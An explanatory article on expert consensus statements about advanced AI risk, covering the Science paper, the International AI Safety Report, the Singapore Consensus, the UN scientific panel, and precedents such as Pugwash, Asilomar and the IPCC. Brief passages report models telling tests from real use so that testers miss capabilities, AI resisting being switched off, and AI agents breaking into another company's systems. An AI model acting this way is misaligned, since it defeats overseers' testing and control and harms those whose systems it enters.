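# Expert consensus statements on the risks of advanced AI and their effect on policy

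## What expert consensus statements on AI risk are

An expert consensus statement is a text that a group of experts issues as their shared view. Experts in medicine and climate science have issued such statements for decades. Statements on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) became common in 2023, when the spread of capable chatbots brought a specialist concern to the attention of heads of government. Since then, groups of scientists, often from rival countries, have published statements ranging in length from a single sentence to well over a hundred pages.

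Most of these texts concern general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The most capable of these systems at any given time are called frontier AI. These systems change within months, but evidence of harm takes longer to gather. Governments may therefore entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A consensus statement gives officials the current judgement of people who know the field while the evidence is still being gathered.

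### Three kinds of statement

| | Consensus paper | Public call | Mandated report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The authors themselves | Organisers, often a campaigning nonprofit | Governments or the United Nations |
| Who may join | Invited co-authors | Many signatories, sometimes anyone | Experts whom governments nominate or the chair recruits |
| Policy advice | Usually several specific measures | One broad demand | None |
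| Main readers | Policymakers, the press, other scientists | The public, governments, companies | Governments |

The best-known consensus paper on AI appeared in October 2023, and the journal *Science* published a revised version in May 2024. Its 24 authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. TIME first called the paper an open letter, then corrected this. The difference matters to signatories. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, had not signed the earlier open letters but joined this paper because its cautiously optimistic tone was closer to his own view. His Berkeley colleague Stuart Russell said that governments had already accepted that the risks were real and were now asking what to do. According to TIME, the paper's recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in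 a May 2023 survey of experts, so the paper mainly added its authors' names to existing proposals.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is an example of a public call. Its single sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The American nonprofit wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. It listed the signatories as "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second group includes Bill Gates and the musician Grimes. Only a very short text could have won the support of such a varied group. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed alongside academics who want the state to license those companies' products, and the sentence commits none of them to any particular measure.

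Mandated reports begin with a request from governments. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report gives evidence relevant to policy decisions but recommends no policy. It also carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of the governments that supported it. Contributors put their names to a summary of the research, which requires much less agreement than a statement of shared belief.

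The United Nations now has its own body for this work, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). Minkara (2026) traces it to a recommendation by an advisory body to the Secretary-General, which had concluded that international talks on AI needed a common factual basis. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel must report every year to the Assembly's new forum on AI governance, covering both opportunities and risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the panel's preliminary report to 1 July 2026.

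The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the drafters started from existing lists of priorities, including some by AI companies, and revised the result over several rounds of comments. A second meeting, in May 2026, produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe as "not a policy document". They reason that rivals can share much of their work on managing risk without losing much competitive advantage. The contributor list gives this some support, since it includes both staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. However,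 the update sorts its research priorities by policy area and argues that better methods will not be enough unless developers face stronger incentives and accountability.

Some texts fit more than one column of the table. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese, Western and other scientists held since October 2023, produce statements that are about as brief as a public call but make policy recommendations like those of a consensus paper. Only the invited participants draft the statements.

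### The risks in question

Misuse is the easiest of the risks to understand. A person uses a system that works as intended to do harm, such as running a fraud, writing malicious software, making sexual images of someone without consent, or seeking help with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

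Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intends, such as when a system invents a fact, produces faulty code or gives dangerous advice. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, increase the risk because people have less chance to step in before an error does damage.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The International AI Safety Report classifies it as a malfunction, though it is far more serious than a wrong answer. In February 2026, the report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause it. It added that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. The July 2026 update to the Singapore Consensus said more bluntly that capabilities and behaviours that undermine human control had become a major challenge for safety testing in practice. Both judgements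 can be true, because a model can distort a test without being able to escape its operators' control.

The last category is harm to society at large, which requires neither malicious use nor malfunction. Millions of people use systems that work well, and their combined choices eliminate some jobs or weaken habits of critical thought. The International AI Safety Report calls these "systemic risks". The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same term for a different concept, the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models, so people who read both can easily confuse the two meanings.

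The statements also cover different risks, and coverage can change even between editions of the same report. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition omits them to concentrate on risks from frontier AI. The claim that "experts agree about the risks of AI" can therefore refer to different sets of risks.

### Pugwash

None of the formats is new. On 9 July 1955, in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement with eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein, who had signed it shortly before he died that April. The Russell–Einstein manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race. It urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to "assemble in conference". Two years later 22 scientists, including four from the Soviet Union, held such a conference in the Canadian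 village of Pugwash, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it.

The manifesto was a public call, but the Pugwash conferences that grew out of it were private. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe invitation-only meetings, usually held once or twice a year, whose participants discreetly passed ideas to political contacts at home. Such meetings are now called track-two dialogue, meaning talks between non-officials from different countries on matters that concern their governments. Communist governments picked their scientists for political reliability and briefed them before each conference. Yet those scientists had easier access to their rulers than Western participants, whose own governments often distrusted them. IDAIS follows the Pugwash model openly enough that Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, introduces it by reference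 to the conferences.

According to Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, historians associate Pugwash above all with two agreements, the 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. There is a plausible account of how Pugwash influenced the second. Soviet participants did not at first accept that each side's power to retaliate could keep both safe. As Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) recount in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, the Americans worked hard to persuade them that missile defences would erode that power and that both sides should therefore limit such defences. The Soviet government, at the time, listened to these scientists. Rani, in a case study of the treaty, concludes that Pugwash probably made a significant contribution but was not strictly necessary, since Soviet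 leaders had other reasons to accept limits.

Bolder claims of influence deserve some suspicion. Lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quote a 1972 report in which Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, credited its proposals with a part in six treaties. Evangelista and colleagues note that he was trying to justify continued state support. Better evidence may never turn up, because participants preferred to do sensitive business in person or by telephone. Kraft and Sachse doubt that anyone can measure this kind of influence, and suggest that the network's longevity is a better sign of its usefulness. The Norwegian Nobel Committee (1995) gave Pugwash and its long-time leader Joseph Rotblat the Peace Prize for their "efforts". In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist von Hippel (2025) adds that politicians are more likely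 to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, a condition that quiet diplomacy tends to obscure.

### Asilomar

The second model comes from biology. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other researchers published a letter asking colleagues to suspend the riskier experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material combined from different organisms. The pause was to last until the field could meet and decide how to proceed. Some 150 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference grounds in California. Most were American scientists, though Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, also counts 16 journalists. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants adopted the principles that containment should be an essential part of an experiment's design and that its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They also sorted experiments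 into classes, each with its own level of containment.

The meeting led directly to policy. The US National Institutes of Health turned its recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* calls them the benchmark for biosafety to this day. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) finds that the European Molecular Biology Organization played a key part in issuing guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. Unlike most signatories of AI statements, the scientists ran the experiments in question, so they could declare a pause themselves. A public agency could also enforce its rules because it funded much of the work. By contrast, companies build frontier AI, largely with private money.

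Historians differ over Asilomar's legacy. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees it as the approach to scientific self-regulation more than any specific rule. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation around Boston, which followed from the same debate, enabled the biotechnology industry to operate there, though one might have expected it to be an obstacle.

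### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the model for mandated reports. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988. Its authors assess published research rather than conduct new studies, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The first assessment came out in 1990, while governments were preparing to negotiate a climate treaty, and gave them an agreed scientific starting point for the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The second, in 1995, informed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The IPCC is usually credited with contributing to these treaties, but global carbon dioxide emissions kept rising for decades.

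The organisers of the International AI Safety Report deliberately followed the IPCC's model. A UK government press release of February 2024, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, names the IPCC as an inspiration for the report's guiding principles. The organisers chose a faster pace than the IPCC, whose assessments take five years or more. ChatGPT had existed for less than five years when the second AI report came out.

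### Main texts, 2017 to December 2026

- January 2017: Participants in a Future of Life Institute conference, held at Asilomar, agree on 23 principles for AI.
- March 2023: The same institute publishes an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- October 2023: Bengio, Hinton and 22 co-authors release the first version of their consensus paper.
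- October 2023: IDAIS scientists meet for the first time, at Ditchley Park in England.
- March 2024: IDAIS scientists in Beijing propose red lines, meaning capabilities, behaviours or uses of AI that nobody should ever permit.
- May 2024: *Science* publishes the revised consensus paper.
- May 2024: Bengio's team publishes an interim version of the International AI Safety Report.
- September 2024: IDAIS scientists in Venice call AI safety a global public good.
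- January 2025: The first full International AI Safety Report appears.
- May 2025: The first Singapore Consensus appears.
- July 2025: IDAIS scientists meet in Shanghai and issue a statement on keeping advanced AI under human control.
- September 2025: Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines ask governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026.
- October 2025: Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence call for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.
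- February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report appears.
- July 2026: The UN Panel publishes its preliminary report.
- July 2026: The updated Singapore Consensus appears.

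## How authors, panel members and signatories are chosen

People decide for themselves whether to sign a public call, since they need only agree with a text the organisers have already written. Longer texts need contributors to write them, so those people must be chosen first. Authors may recruit one another, organisers may invite participants, governments may nominate experts, or the UN General Assembly may appoint a panel. The more formal methods bring in people from more countries, but they do not always lead to fuller disclosure of members' interests.

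### Authors who recruit one another

Researchers can choose the author list of a scholarly article without outside approval. The consensus paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) has 25 authors, one more than the 2023 version. By main affiliation, seven work in the United States, six in Canada, five in Britain, four in China, two in Israel and one in Germany. Sixteen of the 25 are at four universities: five at Berkeley, four each at Toronto and Oxford, and three at Tsinghua in Beijing. None works in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

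Some of them had worked together before. The paper cites a 2017 article by Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell and a colleague on whether an AI system would let people switch it off. It also cites a piece by Bengio, Gillian Hadfield, Russell and two others that *Science* had published weeks earlier.

Most of the authors are computer scientists. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before publication, brought fame and an outside perspective more than technical knowledge. Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Xue Lan, who studies public policy at Tsinghua, have expertise more relevant to the paper, half of which concerns regulation.

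At least seven authors declare a present or past role at a company. Jeff Clune advises Google DeepMind, and Dragan joined it after the group wrote the manuscript. Hadfield advised OpenAI on policy until 2023. Shai Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Dawn Song, Trevor Darrell and Abbeel run or co-founded start-ups. Counting Dragan, four of the five Berkeley authors have a company tie.

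The paper calls on the largest companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and on governments to hold them liable for harms they could have foreseen, so it is hard to read as a favour to those companies. Founders of smaller firms have less to lose, however, because the paper recommends the closest scrutiny for the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers.

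### Invitation by organisers

The Singapore Consensus came out of meetings run jointly by a government agency, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and two nonprofits: the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. All three supplied staff for the secretariat and for the team that coordinated the writing.

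Seven of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee co-wrote the *Science* paper: Bengio, Russell, Song, Xue, Tegan Maharaj, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The other seven include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI developers set up. Industry was also represented among the contributors.

Besides the committee members, Bengio and colleagues list more than 90 contributors to the update, including staff of Meta, Microsoft and Ant Group as well as the companies already mentioned. Officials came from the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea, from the EU's AI Office and from India's electronics ministry. Two contributors work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. No American government body appears on the list. The civil society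 groups range from ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, to the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded. More than 20 contributors work for organisations in Singapore, where the meeting was held.

The contributors give their views "in their individual capacities", according to a note on their page. An OpenAI researcher can therefore help draft a research priority without committing OpenAI to fund it. For the same reason, a company's name beside a contributor's is no evidence that the company agrees.

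### Nomination by governments

Governments nominate the Expert Advisory Panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. The 30 countries that Britain invited to the Bletchley summit have one seat each, as do the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). As of July 2025, the UK government's membership list has 31 names and two vacancies. About 20 of the nominees work for governments, public agencies or international organisations. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, and the United States nominated a deputy general counsel from the Department of Commerce. Brazil, Chile, China and India chose academics, and Japan chose Sony's chief technology officer.

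Governments had a practical reason to send officials, because nominees are also supposed to promote the report's findings at home. But the panel's official task is to advise the chair on content, and a lawyer at a commerce ministry may have little to add on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The February 2026 edition still lists China among the nominating countries, but no longer the United States.

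The chair appoints the writers. The 2026 edition has 33, mostly from universities, think tanks and small research organisations. None lists an AI developer as an employer. Almost all work in Europe or North America, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is the clearest exception. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments "where appropriate". Companies took part only as reviewers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on a draft, as did 30 civil society organisations. Five of those 30, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employ writers of the report, so the review was not wholly external.

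### Appointment by the General Assembly

The UN Panel has the most elaborate procedure. In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and then recommend 40 people. The criteria were expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary outlook, and a balance of regions and sexes. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible.

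Governments disagreed about how much they should influence the choice of experts. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes them in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the compromise, anyone could apply, and the Secretary-General would give "due consideration" to member states' nominations.

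The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for every seat. At least one government screened its applicants first. Under a notice from the University of Jijel (2025), in Algeria, each regional conference was allotted seven applications and the national research directorate ten. A senior official at the ministry of higher education was then to approve the names before anyone applied online.

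The least visible step is the cut from 2,600 applicants to 40 panel members. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres credits an "independent review" by three bodies within the UN system, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The FAQ repeats the criteria but doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed them against one another. When the Assembly voted on the list, the Inquirer reported, a US delegate objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The US had other motives for objecting, including distrust of any international body with authority over AI, but the UN has published little that would answer the complaint about transparency.

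The panel's membership is far more varied than that of any of the other groups. Nineteen members are women and 21 are men. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives their nationalities. Under the UN's usual regional groups, 15 members come from Western Europe and allied countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. As the resolution required, the members elected one co-chair from a developed country, Bengio of Canada, and one from a developing country, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

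Nationality is a loose guide to where panel members work. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, at least seven members work mainly at American universities or companies, though only two are American nationals. The members from Senegal, Iran, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis all teach in the United States. Of the eight Africans, three hold posts in the United States, Canada and Switzerland, and a fourth is a professor in Luxembourg who also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. The cap of two members per country therefore restricts nationality more than workplace. A mix of nationalities still has some value, because a scientist who grew up in Dakar may notice things that a colleague from Boston would miss.

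### The same people on several lists

Some names appear repeatedly. The table shows seven people's roles in the *Science* paper, the two most recent comparable texts and the UN Panel.

| | *Science* paper, 2024 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Author | Chair | Steering committee | Co-chair |
| Stuart Russell | Author | Senior adviser | Steering committee | None |
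| Andrew Yao | Author | Senior adviser | Steering committee | None |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Author | Senior adviser | Steering committee | None |
| Sören Mindermann | Author | Scientific adviser to the chair (planning phase) | Lead writer | None |
| Stephen Casper | None | Writer | Lead writer | None |
| Stephen Clare | None | Lead writer | Contributor | None |

The first four also convene IDAIS. Altogether, nine of the 25 *Science* authors worked on the 2026 safety report, the 2026 Singapore Consensus or both, so when these texts agree, some people are agreeing with their own earlier work.

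The UN Panel is an exception, as few of its members have links to the other texts. Bengio is the only one who co-wrote the *Science* paper. Four others have links elsewhere: Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to its advisory panel, and Leslie Teo contributed to the Singapore update. The other 35 members appear on none of these lists. An open call with national quotas evidently brought in people whom private invitations had missed. The UN Panel's members then elected Bengio, the best-connected scientist in the field, as a co-chair.

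Complaints about narrow networks predate all of these panels. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) published an investigation by The Citizens, a campaigning group, into the advisers and staff of a new British government unit. The group warned of undue influence by private interests and of links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much research on extreme AI risks. The unit later became the AI Security Institute, which now supplies nine of the 14 members of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat. David Krueger, one of the *Science* authors, had been a research director at the unit.

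Kahl (2026), who publishes a newsletter on governance, accepts in *One Expert, Many Seats* that each of Bengio's roles may be properly managed by itself, but objects that nobody has shown who checks the combination. Bengio chairs the report and founded Mila, the Montreal institute where the other five members of the report's secretariat work. In April 2025, according to Kahl, the British government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition. The government's first reason was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair, which explains why Mila was the obvious supplier but not who checks Bengio's combined roles. Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research fund, and leads a project that the fund supports.

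Bengio and colleagues describe the report's contributors as a diverse group whose drafts go through several rounds of outside review. The list of names partly supports the claim of diversity. Sayash Kapoor, a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are prominent critics of the idea that AI will soon escape human control. The economist Daron Acemoglu, another senior adviser, is better known for work on jobs and inequality than for concern about extinction. Few people both understand frontier AI and have the standing to address heads of government, so some repetition of names was probably unavoidable. The repetition would be easier to defend if the chair disclosed more about how the writers were chosen.

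### Company staff, donors and disclosure

By Oweke's count, four of the UN Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. According to their biographies, Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that, during the appointment debate, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated.

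The UN says members act for themselves. Guterres said in February 2026 that they would be independent of any government, company or institution, CGTN (2026) reported. They have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. That promise does little about habits of thought or the shares an employee may own. Barral, for example, does not need instructions from Google to know what would be awkward for the company.

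There are still good reasons to include people who work for AI developers. Developers know things about their systems that outsiders learn late or never, and the Singapore update's companion report on AI agents relied on their accounts of current practice. But a panel might be able to consult them without making them members. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a main expert committee without direct ties to industry or government. Similarly, under European Commission rules (2025), experts on the scientific panel that helps enforce the EU's AI Act should be independent of every provider of AI systems and should declare their interests publicly. That panel supports enforcement against companies, so the case for excluding their staff is stronger there than for a body that only summarises research.

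On disclosure the UN rules are strict about what members must tell the UN and loose about what the public may see. Candidates had to reveal every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep the information up to date. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the July report contained no individual declarations. They compare three other bodies:

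- The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The climate panel, the IPCC, keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish its members' declarations and to set up a committee that can exclude a member from a topic. They stress that they have no evidence of capture. Although its authors were assembled informally, the *Science* paper is more open than the UN Panel about declared interests, because its acknowledgements list the company roles its authors declared.

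Money raises a similar problem. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy built on the fortune of eBay's founder, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. It does not give amounts or conditions, or separate cash from help in kind. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling donations so that no single donor's money pays for a particular output.

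The complaint became sharper in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such links are easy to miss in a list of members' employers, which is a good argument for publishing the full declarations.

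Outsiders might also shape the text through the secretariat. Oweke writes that member states did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. The office coordinates it anyway, and it helped to review the candidates. Its head, Amandeep Gill, was also the UN's nominee to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. The UN replies that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings do not need UN approval. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel, not the office, on matters of substance. This is a sensible safeguard, but the panel had to start without settled rules of procedure because governments could not agree on any. The co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules they will apply.

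### Poorer countries

Poorer countries have no authors on the *Science* paper and few contributors to the Singapore Consensus, whose update had contributors from only 13 countries. They take part in the International AI Safety Report mainly as advisers and reviewers. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia nominated experts, and African companies and research centres commented on a draft, but hardly any of the 33 writers work in the developing world. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in one of the report's three forewords that safety in the Global South depends on inclusion and fair access to computing power, but the report has no chapter on either subject. Bengio and colleagues say they kept to risks at the frontier partly because the UN Panel would cover broader concerns.

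So the UN Panel now has most of the responsibility for representing poorer countries, which depends on the topics it covers as well as on who its members are. At the appointment debate, Iran insisted that the "voice of developing countries must be heard", and China wanted the panel to treat help with building technical capacity as a core issue. The preliminary report does cover agriculture, African languages and unequal access to computing. Tucker and colleagues nevertheless find that it gives more prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and that these priorities match the research of some of the panel's best-known members. In October, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) repeated the criticism, asking why the panel had devoted its first thematic brief to AI agents that broke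 into another company's systems.

The panel defends the July report as a first baseline, written in three months, that concentrated on some of the most pressing issues and would lead to wider consultation. That defence is partly fair, but the eight African members among the panel's 40 can do little for African priorities if the panel does not disclose how it picks its topics.

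## Writing the text and settling disagreement

Limiting a text's scope avoids some disagreements, because its authors need not agree on questions it does not cover. People who write consensus papers or organise public calls choose their own limits, but governments have imposed two important ones on mandated reports. The authors cannot recommend policies, and the UN Panel cannot deal with military AI.

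### The ban on recommendations

The original mandate of the IPCC, the model for mandated reports on AI, included making policy recommendations, according to *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), a study for a proposed panel on antimicrobial resistance. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* traces the move away from this role to the first assessment, from 1988 to 1990, when one IPCC working group debated policy options. Participants from rich countries far outnumbered those from poor ones, and several developing countries did not want such a body to become the main place where climate policy was made. Governments therefore created a separate negotiating committee in 1990, and the working group turned to the economic and social aspects of climate change. Since then the IPCC has described its work as relevant to policy but never prescriptive, a rule that began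 partly as a way to keep decisions in a forum where poor countries had more weight.

The UN General Assembly made the same division in one resolution. The UN Panel produces an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and governments discuss what to do at a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The founding procedures of the International AI Safety Report, which appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), similarly require neutrality on policy issues and forbid recommendations.

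Neutrality lets governments with very different policies support one account of the evidence. It also keeps scientists within their expertise, since knowing how a model behaves gives them no special authority on how much risk a society should accept. United Nations University (2025) advises scientific panels to avoid prescribing policy but to make their findings directly applicable to decisions. Oweke, the former UN negotiator, calls this balance fragile because governments want assessments that consider political realities and scientists need freedom from political influence.

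The main argument against the ban is that nobody can say exactly where description ends and advice begins. Mahony's best example is the IPCC's "burning embers" diagram, whose bands of blurred colour show how the effects of climate change worsen as temperatures rise. When the IPCC introduced it in the third assessment, in 2001, a reviewer for the US government objected that even implying there was enough evidence to judge what was dangerous came too close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers thought it put the onset of danger far too late. In the next round an American reviewer found the chapter almost "theological", while a German one wanted it to say more about the political target of 2°C. For the fifth assessment the authors proposed relating the diagram to targets of 1.5°C and 2°C. At the session where governments approved the summary, Britain, with Slovenia's support, proposed deleting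 all the dotted lines to make the diagram look neutral.

A list of options can also steer policy without recommending anything. Many scenarios in the IPCC's fifth assessment relied on bioenergy with carbon capture, which means burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. The assessment did not tell governments to adopt this unproven technology, but national plans have increasingly included it since 2015. Mahony cites two scholars, Beck and Oomen, who argue that the IPCC set out to describe the possible paths but ended up steering policy toward particular ones.

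The same could happen with AI. One of the 2026 safety report's three chapters is about managing risk, with sections on technical safeguards, openly released models and the resilience of society. No section title mentions pausing or banning development. That choice may be right for a survey of existing research, but it affects which options officials will have in mind after reading it.

The UN Panel has come closer to recommending policy. In its preliminary report, it writes that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with voluntary measures. It also says that AI developers, governments and scientists need more sustained ways to talk to one another, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option". Because the UN created the panel, its advice on whether the UN should host such a platform may not be neutral. In practice, a ban on policy recommendations often changes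 the wording more than the content, so that "governments should" becomes "more is needed". In Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, a critic argues that questions such as how states should attract private investment in AI were never purely scientific.

Ottmar Edenhofer, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch have proposed a middle course, which Mahony summarises. Scientists would act as map-makers, setting out several routes to a goal, the consequences and side benefits of each, and how people with different values might judge them. On AI, a panel could then compare what licensing and legal liability would each be likely to achieve, and leave the choice to governments. But a shortage of facts makes this difficult for now. The UN Panel lists the real-world effectiveness of governance measures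 among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, and that may be the best current reason for not recommending any of them.

### The military exclusion

The resolution that created the UN Panel limits its work to "the non-military domain", a limit that became stricter as diplomats negotiated. The second draft by the UN General Assembly only noted that the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the panel, concerned non-military matters. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the next draft, of 24 June 2025, made the exclusion explicit. The final text applies the exclusion to everything the panel and the Global Dialogue do.

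Governments discuss military AI separately. The UN General Assembly's earlier resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, contains the reverse of the same clause, excluding civilian AI. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that states and nongovernmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for an "informal exchange" on what military AI means for peace and security, the first such gathering under UN auspices.

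Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that presses for human rights in digital policy, warned during the negotiations that leaving military uses out of the panel's mandate might exclude many dual-use systems, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. In its first report, the UN Panel considers the risk that terrorists and other non-state groups will use AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but it treats the same risk from militaries as outside its mandate, even though one model could help both.

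### Common terms and separate chapters

Once authors from different fields have a scope, they need a common vocabulary. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew on sources that defined and classified things in incompatible ways. It includes a glossary of 15 terms and states that it does not claim its definitions are better than others. This made agreement easier because contributors could accept the definitions for this document without giving up the ones they preferred.

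Some of the glossary's definitions avoid old disputes. For example, it defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish goals", which leaves aside whether a machine understands anything or is conscious. Other definitions separate questions that people often confuse. Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the system meets the need it was built for. If a chatbot flatters its users because its specification rewards pleasing them, an engineer may call it a success and a psychologist may call it a failure. With separate terms, they can see that they disagree only about validation.

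Drafters also borrow terms from earlier texts. The Singapore drafters took their definition of general-purpose AI from the International AI Safety Report. The UN Panel uses the phrase "evidence dilemma" and cites the same report, which Bengio also chaired, so the shared phrase does not show that two groups of experts reached the idea independently.

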